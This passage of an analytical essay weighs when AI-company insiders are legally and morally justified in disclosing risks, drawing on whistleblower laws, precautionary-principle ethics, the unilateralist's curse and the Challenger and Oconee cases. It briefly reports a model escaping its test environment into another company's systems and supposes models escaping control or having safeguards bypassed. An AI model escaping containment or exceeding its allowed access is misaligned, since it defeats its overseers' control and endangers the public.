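The reply based on "endangered" is more promising, and a case on workplace safety gives it some support. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London over a badly maintained air-conditioning system that could have spread the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease. The prosecution did not have to prove that the bacteria had reached anyone, because a possibility of danger was enough. That statute used the word "risks", so the case doesn't settle what "endangered" means. A tribunal would also have to decide how likely a harm must be before it endangers someone, since a one-in-a-billion chance endangers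 nobody in any ordinary sense. A 1% chance of thousands of deaths seems comfortably high enough.

The Act sets no minimum number of victims and does not list which causes of danger count, and it cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. It is stricter about going public. Someone who goes public usually needs a special reason, such as having already told her employer, and her disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. The seriousness of the danger is one of those circumstances, so a large possible harm can help her case here even if it is improbable.

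### "Imminent or manifest danger" in the European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches of EU law that have happened or are "very likely to occur", so the likelihood requirement applies to the breach, not the harm. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If the evaluator's company has ignored a 1% chance that its model escapes control, it has quite possibly broken that rule. She could then report it directly to a public authority without showing that the harm is likely. But if the company has done everything the Act requires and a 1% risk remains, there may be no breach to report.

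The phrase "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest" matters only if she wants to go public. The directive protects her if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may constitute such a danger, for example in an emergency or where there is "a risk of irreversible damage". A harm within three years is hardly imminent, and a 1% chance may not be manifest. But the wording about irreversible damage helps her, because thousands of deaths would be irreversible and she might not be able to recall an escaped model. That wording brings the rule close to the last-chance test for dangers that have no date.

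Even without imminent danger, the directive protects her if she goes public after the authorities have received her report and failed to take appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. An imminent or manifest danger therefore mostly lets her go public sooner. For a risk spread over three years, a three-month wait may be acceptable, unless the company is about to do something it can't undo. The directive also protects contractors, job applicants and former workers. But it works through the laws of EU member states, so an evaluator in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on it.

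Ganz and Koch do not recommend that American lawmakers protect public disclosures, because they think such protection has no precedent in the United States. Most laws for private companies do lack it, but the federal Act protected both Chambers and MacLean after they had gone to the press. An air marshal can therefore have more freedom to warn the public than an AI evaluator in California. One reason to treat them differently is that a company's secrets may include details of a dangerous capability, and LawAI warns that protecting their publication could help criminals or foreign governments copy it.

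### Bills in Congress

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The main proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would apply the words "substantial and specific danger" to the AI industry and add national security to public health and safety. It has no minimum number of deaths or list of causes. The bill's definition refers to a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger that AI may pose. This helps the evaluator because her managers have read her results and done nothing, and "may" allows for a danger that is only possible. She would still have to persuade a judge that a 1% chance is substantial and specific.

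Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with a real incident. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They conclude that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told the government. SB 53 would have required her to foresee more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, while a serious break-in at another company might have been enough under Grassley's bill.

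The bill has made little visible progress. The House version went to a committee the day it was introduced in May 2025, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, still listed that as its last action in March 2026. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote, and noted that the amendment covers contractors. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, asks for further changes in its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), including protection against threats to an employee's visa, since many AI researchers in the United States would have to leave the country if they lost their jobs.

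Two broader bills have moved in the opposite direction. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a section against retaliation in the June 2026 draft of that act. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of the draft in July, left the section out. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that an employee could still report an incident through the bill's new channel but might lose her job afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would also override SB 53. If a court decided that this included SB 53's whistleblower section, the evaluator would lose the only American law written for her situation, and the bill would not replace it.

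### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under its disputed passage, the government could block the release of a model that "imminently" risked more than 50 deaths or injuries, or damage of over $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the threshold came from California law, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include "imminently". That word matters far more than the numerical threshold for the evaluator's danger, because a 1% chance spread over three years is hard to call imminent.

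The government would also need a court order. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. This omission is serious when the catastrophe is unlikely, because the harm from delaying a product is certain and easy to estimate, while the benefit is a reduction in a small probability, which a judge could easily overlook.

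Cimino compared the power to the way the government deals with urgent workplace dangers. US workplace safety law lets officials ask a court to act against an imminent danger, which it defines generously to include a danger that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously hurt someone before ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. A similar definition for AI would tie imminence to how quickly the government can act, so it would fit dangers with no known date much better. But it would still require the harm to be reasonably expected, and a 1% chance might not meet that requirement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects the comparison altogether because mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to stop a model before arguing about it in court.

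Anthropic reasonably worries that officials could abuse a power to halt models by using it against any they disliked. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised a revised draft, and that Cimino said it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds. Cimino also said the draft would leave states free to pass their own whistleblower laws. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists whistleblower protections among the proposals in the policy framework the draft came from.

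The rules for whistleblowers and for blocking models need to cover the same risks. If a state protects an evaluator who reports a 1% risk, but the government can act only against imminent risks, her report may have no effect.

### The 1% example under each law

| Law or bill | Words for the danger | Does the evaluator's 1% qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | "Substantial and specific danger" | Doubtful, and only if she works for the federal government |
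| New York | "Substantial and specific danger" | Arguable, even if she is a contractor |
| Illinois | "Substantial and specific danger", believed in good faith | Arguable |
| California's SB 53 | "Specific and substantial danger" from a "foreseeable and material risk" | Arguable if she is on the company's safety staff, no if she is a contractor |
| UK | "Is being or is likely to be endangered" | Probably, if exposure to the risk counts as danger |
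| EU, reporting to an authority | A breach that has happened or is "very likely to occur" | Yes, if the company has broken the AI Act |
| EU, going public at once | "Imminent or manifest danger" | Doubtful, though "irreversible damage" helps |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | "Substantial and specific" danger that AI may pose | Arguable |
| Anthropic's draft (power to block a model) | "Imminently" risks more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Probably not |

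These verdicts are partly guesses, because no court has ruled on a case like hers. They apply only to reports made to a recipient the law allows. If she posted her results online, hardly any American law covering private-sector employees would protect her.

A 2016 federal law also gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the evaluator reports a lawful danger and includes technical details, SB 53 might protect her from being fired even though this immunity didn't apply. She would be wise to see a lawyer first and to leave out any detail the attorney general doesn't need.

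An evaluator's job may also count against her. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer can argue that an evaluator who reports a danger is just doing her job, and so isn't a whistleblower. They want laws to protect such reports explicitly. Otherwise, the people who know most about a model's dangers could have weaker protection than a colleague who heard about them secondhand.

### Legal protection and moral justification

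Suppose an employee and a contractor run a test together and get an alarming result. SB 53 may protect the employee if she reports it, but it doesn't protect the contractor. If the danger justifies her in breaking a promise of confidentiality, it also justifies him, though he risks more by speaking, which may affect whether he has a duty to do so.

The law can also protect a disclosure that is hard to defend morally. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting people whatever their motives. This is a good rule, because employers would otherwise make the case about the whistleblower's character. Under it, someone who reasonably believes in a danger can report it mainly to ruin a rival and still keep his job.

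These laws also mostly leave out the part of the serious-harm test that concerns whether a disclosure would make a difference. None requires the evaluator to show that her report will reduce the danger. Legislators deal with the question indirectly by limiting who can receive the information, since a report to an attorney general is less likely to backfire than a post on the internet. That is a sensible general rule, but if nobody in the attorney general's office understands the report, a permitted disclosure may do no good, while a careful conversation with a journalist might do a lot.

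MacLean's case shows that the legal and moral questions can be very different. Most of the litigation was about the phrase "specifically prohibited by law", which judges disagreed about until 2015. MacLean couldn't have known how they would read it when he called the reporter in 2003. Whether he was right to call depended on what he already knew about the flights, the alert and the officials who had ignored him.

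## Disclosing as a precaution when the odds are unknown

Robert MacLean knew which flights would have no marshals, and for how long. An insider at an AI company usually knows much less about the danger that worries her. An evaluator who estimates a 1% chance that a model will escape human control might admit, if pressed, that the true figure could be 0.01% or 20%. She faces deep uncertainty, in which nobody has enough evidence to rely on any particular probability.

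Economists distinguish unknown odds from ordinary risk, where people know the odds, as in roulette. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) repeats an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number. Sunstein thinks the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years may be just as hard to estimate, and sees no obvious basis for choosing 10% over 60%.

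The evaluator can't solve this problem by treating every possibility as equally likely, which Sunstein considers arbitrary. If she lists two possibilities, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 50%. If she splits catastrophe into an escaped model and an AI-designed plague, the chance rises to 67%, although she has learned nothing new.

Sometimes she can decide without knowing the odds. She can use what Sunstein calls breakeven analysis and check whether her decision is the same across the whole range of plausible figures. Suppose an accident would kill 10,000 people, its probability is between 1% and 10%, and a report has at least a one-in-ten chance of preventing it. Even at 1%, the report saves at least ten lives in expectation. If she thinks breaking her promise is about as bad as one death, she should report. But this method fails if the range is so wide that the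 answer changes within it, or if she can't tell whether a report would help at all. Precautionary principles are meant for such cases.

### A threat, some evidence and a response

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against grave threats before the evidence is conclusive. Governments have put versions of it into many environmental agreements. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes three parts that every application of the principle has:

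- a harm condition, which sets how bad the threatened outcome must be;
- a knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence there must be for the threat;
- a recommended precaution.

People can fill in these parts very differently. A strict version would ban any activity that could cause irreversible harm. A milder one would apply only if there is some scientific evidence of the harm, and would then require only a safer substitute, if a feasible one exists.

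De George's conditions for whistleblowing fit the same pattern. The threat is serious harm, the evidence is documents that would convince an impartial observer, and the response is going public. An insider who can't meet his evidence condition could look for a version that requires less evidence and recommends a milder response. But she has to consider that most precautionary principles are for governments, which can order a company to stop. An insider can only tell people who might stop it, and she has to break a promise to do so.

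### Gardiner's conditions for guarding against the worst case

The simplest rule for deciding without probabilities is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with an example that Sunstein quotes. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is clearly the better choice.

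Gardiner recommends maximin only when a decision meets three conditions adapted from the philosopher John Rawls and the threat is realistic. Steel's restatement of the rule also requires that the precaution be certain to avert the catastrophe.

| Condition | Does a disclosure about AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Mostly, though expert surveys give a rough idea of the total risk |
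| The threat is realistic | Yes, if the insider can explain how the harm would come about |
| Staying silent could end in an unacceptable outcome | Yes |
| She gives up little by speaking | Perhaps for a private report, but not for a leak that ends careers and exposes trade secrets |
| Speaking is certain to avert the catastrophe | No, because someone else has to act on what she says |

AI disclosures most clearly fail the last condition. Maximin favours option B because the worst that B can bring is a slap on the wrist. But if an insider publishes a dangerous capability, the worst outcome is that somebody uses it to kill everyone, which is also the worst outcome of staying silent. Maximin then gives her no reason to prefer speaking or staying silent. It favours speaking only if what she reveals could not plausibly cause a catastrophe itself.

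Both Steel and Sunstein discuss the complaint that Gardiner's rule is trivial, since everyone agrees that we should avert a catastrophe if doing so requires almost no sacrifice. The complaint is fair when the rule is used to guide climate policy, where precautions are expensive. It is less damaging for whistleblowing because some disclosures require little sacrifice, such as a confidential report to a regulator about a skipped safety test. A rule under which employees should make such reports is useful even if it is obvious.

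### Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm

Sunstein's own rule is looser than Gardiner's. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and the probabilities may be unknown. Managers of AI companies are similarly tempted to delay precautions, since another month of tests costs them revenue immediately.

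In his 2024 essay, Sunstein narrows the rule, arguing that preparing for the worst makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the options offer roughly similar gains, and the precaution doesn't cause very large losses. He warns that eliminating every worst case from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. That is a good argument against banning AI, but most whistleblowers ask for far less. If a disclosure leads a regulator to require a missing test, the public might get a new model a few weeks late.

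Sunstein also imagines a society that faces as many as a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spends heavily to eliminate even one, it may have nothing left for dangers that are very likely to hurt people. An insider has a similar problem with her credibility. If she reports every catastrophe she can imagine, people may no longer believe her by the time she has good evidence of one. So she needs some evidence of a threat before she reports it, even if she can't estimate its probability.

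Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) sets out a companion principle: when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should accept some burden now to keep the ability to prevent it later. This gives an insider a reason to hesitate, because she can't take back a disclosure but can still make one later if she waits. Like the last-chance test, it also gives her a reason to act before her company does something irreversible. A confidential report that gets the company to wait can preserve both her choice about going public and the chance to prevent the harm.

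### Steel's demand for proportion

Steel thinks a precaution should be proportionate to the threat, and he proposes two tests for this. The first, consistency, requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution not also count against it. The second, efficiency, favors the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

Suppose an insider relies on the rule "Prevent anything that might possibly contribute to human extinction." The rule forbids releasing her company's model, but it also forbids leaking the model's code, because nobody can rule out that the leak would contribute to extinction. She therefore can't consistently use it to justify the leak. A better rule would be "If there is specific evidence that an act could kill thousands of people, tell someone who can check it." A failed test is specific evidence against the release, and there is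 normally no comparable evidence against a private report to a regulator. Under the efficiency test, she should then try that report before going to a newspaper, if it is likely to work as well.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* criticizes Steel for leaving words like "catastrophic" and "irreversible" vague. It also says he may count the same danger two or three times, because he wants caution in how scientists read the evidence, in how governments choose rules and in the rules themselves. An insider could easily make the same mistake. She might treat an ambiguous test result as a safety failure, assume the worst about what the failure means, and then choose a drastic response because the stakes are so high. Each step sounds prudent, but together they could lead her to treat a software bug as an emergency. She should report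 the result as ambiguous and apply caution only once, when she decides what to do about it.

### Precaution cuts both ways

The most serious objection to disclosing as a precaution is that the disclosure may itself do grave harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein argues that strong forms of the principle are paralysing because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The objection matters even more for an insider who doesn't know the odds, because she can't tell whether disclosure is more likely to help or to backfire.

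Pessimism doesn't settle whether to disclose when the odds are unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case: we should act as if probabilities were unfavourable when we lack precise ones, and worse outcomes deserve extra attention in any case. But an insider who assumes the worst about her company's model should also assume the worst about her leak. If she is pessimistic only about the model, she has already decided to speak and is using the principle as an excuse.

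In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and told his colleagues. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) credits him with setting off Britain's bomb project. That probably overstates his role, since a 1940 memorandum by the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did more to persuade the government. Still, the disclosure he made as a precaution against a German bomb helped to create weapons that could cause another catastrophe. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project.

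### Sagar's objection and a reply

Rahul Sagar, a political theorist who studies state secrets, doubts that a leaker can know enough to justify a leak. An official usually sees only part of a secret programme. She may not know what constraints the decision-makers faced, or what else will follow from revealing it. Sagar told Noden (2016, *Politics*) that apparent wrongdoing "might actually be part of a very complicated game". She also learns little from past leaks, Sagar points out, because secrecy often prevents a full accounting of the harm they did (2013, *Creaky Leviathan*).

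An AI insider can be wrong in the same way. Suppose an engineer learns that a model failed a test of whether it would help make a biological weapon, and that the company is going ahead with the release. He may not know that the test was faulty, that another team has since added a safeguard, or that the company has already told the government.

Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, reply that this is true of every choice people make under uncertainty. They argue that Sagar asks too much, because nobody could justify blowing the whistle if they had to foresee all the unintended consequences. They would instead require a whistleblower to tell a particular audience something informative, say nothing she knows is false, and reveal nothing for which she lacks adequate evidence.

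Kumar and Santoro are right that ignorance of some consequences can't be enough to forbid a disclosure. Managers can't foresee all the consequences of releasing a model either, so Sagar's argument would rule out releases too. But their reply, like Boot's defence of junior officials, works best for clear wrongdoing. Their examples of what can outweigh a leaker's ignorance are evidence of a crime or of a gross violation of rights, and a failed safety test may be evidence of neither. If there is time and asking won't get him fired, the engineer should therefore ask his managers what they did about the test, since he would learn something even if they refused to answer.

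According to Manosevitz, Sagar argues in *Secrets and Leaks* that leakers and the press expose questionable secret programmes more effectively than the courts or Congress, largely because Congress depends on the executive for its information. An AI regulator that knows only what companies tell it has the same weakness. Sagar would allow a leak that reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear and convincing evidence and poses no disproportionate threat to public safety. He also wants the leaker to use "the least drastic means" and give her name, so that the public can judge her motives. Kumar and Santoro would accept an anonymous disclosure if the law doesn't protect the leaker, which seems reasonable when others can check the documents without knowing who sent them.

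### The unilateralist's curse

An insider may also forget that other people have the same secret. Suppose five employees know how to get past a model's safeguards against helping anyone make a nerve agent. Each wants to do what is best for the world and independently estimates how many lives publishing the method would save. In fact, publishing it would lead to 100 more deaths in expectation.

| Employee | Estimated effect of publishing |
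|---|---|
| Anna | 260 lives lost |
| Ben | 170 lives lost |
| Carla | 90 lives lost |
| David | 20 lives lost |
| Emma | 40 lives saved |
| **Average** | **100 lives lost** |

The group is right on average, and four of the five would keep quiet, but Emma publishes the method anyway. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the person who most overrates an action decides for everyone. The ten engineers who knew about a skipped test faced the same problem.

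The unilateralist's curse gets worse as more people learn the secret. Bostrom and colleagues model a case where the true harm of acting is as large as a typical error in people's estimates. One person would wrongly act about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The model assumes that everyone's errors are independent, but employees of one company read the same internal messages and probably share many of the same errors. Each additional colleague should therefore raise the risk by less than the model predicts. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among people whose errors are independent.

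Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. People can pool what they know, though this is awkward when the dispute is over whether to spread the information. They can demand a margin of safety before acting. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as a typical error. Typical errors in the example are about 100 lives, so Emma's estimate of 40 is far too small to justify acting. People can also defer to the group, such as by holding a vote or imagining how one would go.

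The last remedy would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, because most officials with access presumably opposed a leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit this, but answer that a fair vote might include outsiders and that we may be more likely to remember leaks that turned out well. Both points are reasonable. The first is especially relevant to AI, because a vote among employees whose wealth depends on the company would leave out nearly everyone at risk.

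They also accept that deferring to colleagues could make things worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. Fear of dismissal and lawsuits probably has that effect in AI companies. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, a forum discussion, goes further and suggests that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. One of its examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. But Petrov is an odd model for a whistleblower because he declined to raise an alarm.

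The curse is much weaker if Emma tells a regulator instead of publishing online. A regulator can ask the other four what they think before acting, so one person's error leads to questions rather than a published recipe.

### A scale of graded disclosure

The best response to all these problems is graded disclosure, which means revealing more, or telling more people, only as the risk and the evidence grow. Parts of the idea are already common. Sagar's conditions, according to *Live and Let Leak* (2014), include limiting a leak's scale and scope as much as possible. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that companies send regulators detailed evidence about their defences against rogue employees in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit that evidence. In a policy that Stelling and colleagues quote, Microsoft promises to publish its models' test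 results while taking care to minimise "information hazards".

None of these sources sets out a full scale for insiders. The scale below combines their conditions with those of De George, Steel, and Kumar and Santoro.

| What she reveals | To whom | Risk needed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general warning, with no secrets | Anyone | A realistic threat of serious harm, even with unknown odds | An honest belief, with reasons she can give openly |
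| A fact about the company's conduct, such as a skipped test | A regulator first, then the public if the regulator can't or won't act | A plausible route from the conduct to many deaths | First-hand knowledge or a document |
| Test results | A regulator in confidence, with at most a summary for the public | A specific danger, with a decision approaching that would be hard to undo | The results themselves, and a reasonable effort to learn whether the company has fixed the problem |
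| Technical detail that could help someone cause harm | Only people who need it to check or fix the problem, over a secure channel | A grave danger that they can't deal with without the detail | Strong evidence of the danger, and an independent expert's view that sharing the detail is safer than withholding it |

In its discussion of whistleblowers, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. The letter belongs in the first row because its signatories didn't need to reveal any company's secrets. Such a warning needs little evidence because it breaks no confidence and can hardly help a terrorist.

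Emma's method belongs in the last row. She could have started by telling a regulator only that the model's safeguards had failed a named test and that the company planned to release it on Friday. This would have given the regulator a reason to intervene while giving a terrorist very little. If the regulator later needed the method to confirm the failure, Emma could have provided it or the regulator could have demanded it from the company, but the public would never have needed it.

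Graded disclosure makes it less important to know the odds. A confidential report about a skipped test could not plausibly lead to extinction, so its worst case is much better than that of silence, and maximin favours it after all. The regulator can also learn the context that Sagar thinks a leaker lacks. These advantages depend on a competent regulator that can keep a secret. A report may achieve nothing if the regulator has no power to act, and may do harm if hackers can read its files.

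The scale can also be too slow to work through row by row. An insider who learns on Thursday about a dangerous release on Friday may have to start with the test results. Three employees might also each reveal a detail that is harmless alone but helps show how to defeat a safeguard when combined with the others, so an insider should check what is already public before adding a new fact.

A regulator that ignores a clear test result probably doesn't need more technical detail, though a whistleblower may be tempted to reveal more each time people ignore her. If the regulator lacks the power or the will to act, she has a reason to tell a legislator or a journalist that the company failed a test and the regulator did nothing. She can do that without revealing how to make the model fail.

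## Warnings of unlikely disasters, from Challenger to the AI companies

Insiders who warn of a disaster seldom have time to escalate their disclosures step by step, and they rarely have an agreed estimate of the risk. Whether they pass the serious-harm test depends on how strictly one reads it. Under a strict reading, the harm must be more likely than not, and the evidence must be enough to convince an impartial observer. Under an expected-harm reading, the expected number of lives saved must outweigh the damage done by speaking. A precautionary reading requires specific evidence of a realistic threat and a disclosure proportionate to that threat.

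Several famous warnings about AI revealed no secrets, so they didn't need to pass the test at all.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had been worried about the joints for a year.

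Boisjoly's worry began with a launch in January 1985, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C). In *Pre-Disaster Background*, he recalls finding that gas had got past the first O-ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol then tested how well the rubber sprang back after being squeezed. At 100°F it never lost contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. The trouble in flight came within 0.6 seconds of ignition, too soon for a seal that slow to work. Thiokol's managers thought the results too sensitive to release, and NASA didn't see them until July.

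On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. In the memo, which the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* reproduces, he said that if the first seal in one of these joints failed, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. If it didn't, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a full-time team to fix the problem. His boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to the presidential commission on the accident the following February. In October 1985 he asked about 130 experts at a conference for help with the seals, but NASA had told him not to say how urgent the problem was.

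Boisjoly's memo did not breach confidentiality, since he sent it up the management chain, as De George's conditions require. It is also more careful about probability than its language suggests. Boisjoly used "jump ball" to mean roughly even odds, but only once the first seal had failed, and he did not say how likely that failure was.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, took testimony from nearly everyone on the telephone conference that followed. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature for which they had flight data. George Hardy, an official at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. When asked to quantify the danger, Boisjoly said he couldn't because he didn't have the data. He knew only that the cold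 was "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took thirty. One of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then returned to the call and recommended the launch.

Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was ready to fly, but that night they felt they had to show that it wasn't. Lund later told the commission that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that they could never have proved it. Five of the six joints held even on the flight that killed the crew, so a claim that the seals would fail in the cold would have been wrong about most of them.

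This is a serious problem for the strict reading. Boisjoly was right, his evidence was first-hand and the danger was hours away, but he could not have shown before the launch that a disaster was more likely than not. The launch clearly meets the "will do" standard only in hindsight, and whistleblowers need a test they can apply beforehand.

### Feynman's two estimates

NASA did have estimates of the overall danger, but they put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Feynman reported this range in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

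He checked these figures against the record of other rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights with solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might get the failure rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, over the program's 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. That rate is close to the engineers' estimate and more than a thousand times the managers' estimate.

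An expected-harm calculation is only as reliable as the estimate it uses. With seven people on board, the engineers' figure implies about one death for every 14 flights, while management's implies about one for every 14,000. Few people would break a promise over the lower risk, so an insider who accepted her employer's number would have concluded that there was nothing to report.

The engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight could also meet the strict reading if the risk is counted over the whole programme and not just the next launch. At that rate, the loss of a shuttle becomes more likely than not after 69 flights, and NASA was aiming for 24 a year. An engineer could therefore have said with some confidence that the programme would kill a crew within about three years. The same reasoning works for the Pinto, but not for a disaster that can happen only once.

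Feynman was just as critical of how officials treated near misses. Hot gas had eaten into O-rings on earlier flights, in one case a third of the way to the point of failure, and officials described this as a "safety factor of three". He compared it to a bridge that develops a crack a third of the way through a beam when the first lorry crosses. The bridge has no safety factor, because it shouldn't have cracked at all. The O-rings weren't designed to erode, so each eroded ring was evidence that nobody fully understood the joint. An insider can report such evidence without estimating the odds of a disaster.

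### The call that nobody made

The people who could have stopped the launch didn't know about the argument. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to report it to the next level. At about 11.30 that night his colleague Lawrence Mulloy warned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of bad weather at sea, but he didn't mention the O-rings. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the launch would have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

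So a phone call to Aldrich from one of Thiokol's engineers would probably have made a big difference. Suppose it had an 80% chance of delaying the launch. Even if the cold had not raised the risk above the engineers' usual estimate of 1 in 100, the call would have saved about 0.06 lives in expectation. If the cold had raised the risk to 1 in 10, it would have saved more than half a life. The expected benefit is small, but so is the breach, because NASA was Thiokol's customer and already had the charts, though the call would have gone over several people's heads. A call to a newspaper would have been a larger breach and would probably have come too late.

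Boisjoly didn't make the call. He told the commission that he had had his say, and that managers have a right to hear an engineer and then decide. That view is reasonable for most decisions but less convincing here, because the managers who decided were not responsible for the launch.

Boisjoly handed over private documents only after the accident. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he describes giving a commission member a packet of memos and reports, which upset the company's lawyer. Thiokol later told Congress that it had cooperated fully with the investigation and agreed with all the commission's recommendations, but Boisjoly remembered isolation and a hostile workplace.

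### The dam above the Oconee nuclear plant

Challenger is a slightly misleading guide, because the disaster happened and proved the engineers right. Richard Perkins and Lawrence Criscione, risk engineers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), warned of one that still hasn't happened. They were worried about the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina, a three-reactor plant 11 miles downstream from the Jocassee Dam. According to a December 2012 HuffPost feature, if the dam failed completely, water up to 16.8 feet deep could flood the plant, which had a 5-foot flood wall, and the reactors would almost certainly melt down.

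The NRC put the chance of such a failure at about 1 in 3,600 a year, or 1 in 163 over the 22 years then left on the plant's licence. Duke Energy, the plant's operator, had used a figure about ten times lower. By 2005 NRC staff had concluded that Duke's calculation was wrong, and they later found that nearly three dozen plants below dams had used it as a guide. The public knew little of this because the NRC had marked most of the documents "Official Use Only" or "Security-Related Information".

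Perkins had led a 2011 study of the danger, which the NRC published with large parts blacked out. On 14 September 2012 he complained to the agency's inspector general in a letter he also meant for the public (Perkins 2012, *Flooding Nuclear Power Plants Close to Dams*). He alleged that the NRC had deliberately passed off safety information as security information to avoid embarrassment. He gave no flood heights or probabilities, so he could tell people that the agency was hiding something without revealing what it was. When a reporter asked whether there could be a good reason for the secrecy, Perkins said he was "dying to answer that question" but couldn't without discussing the secret parts.

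Four days later, Criscione sent the NRC's chair a 19-page letter with dozens of attachments and copied it to congressional staff. In his covering email, *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station* (Criscione, 2012), he gave the failure rate and wrote that all three reactors would melt down. He added that the deadline for better flood protection had slipped from 2011 to 2016, and that the documents stamped as security information never mentioned terrorism or sabotage. He left the stamp off his own letter. The documents were already stamped when he wrote it, whereas in Robert MacLean's case the government added the secrecy label only after the disclosure. HuffPost obtained Criscione's letter and published it that autumn.

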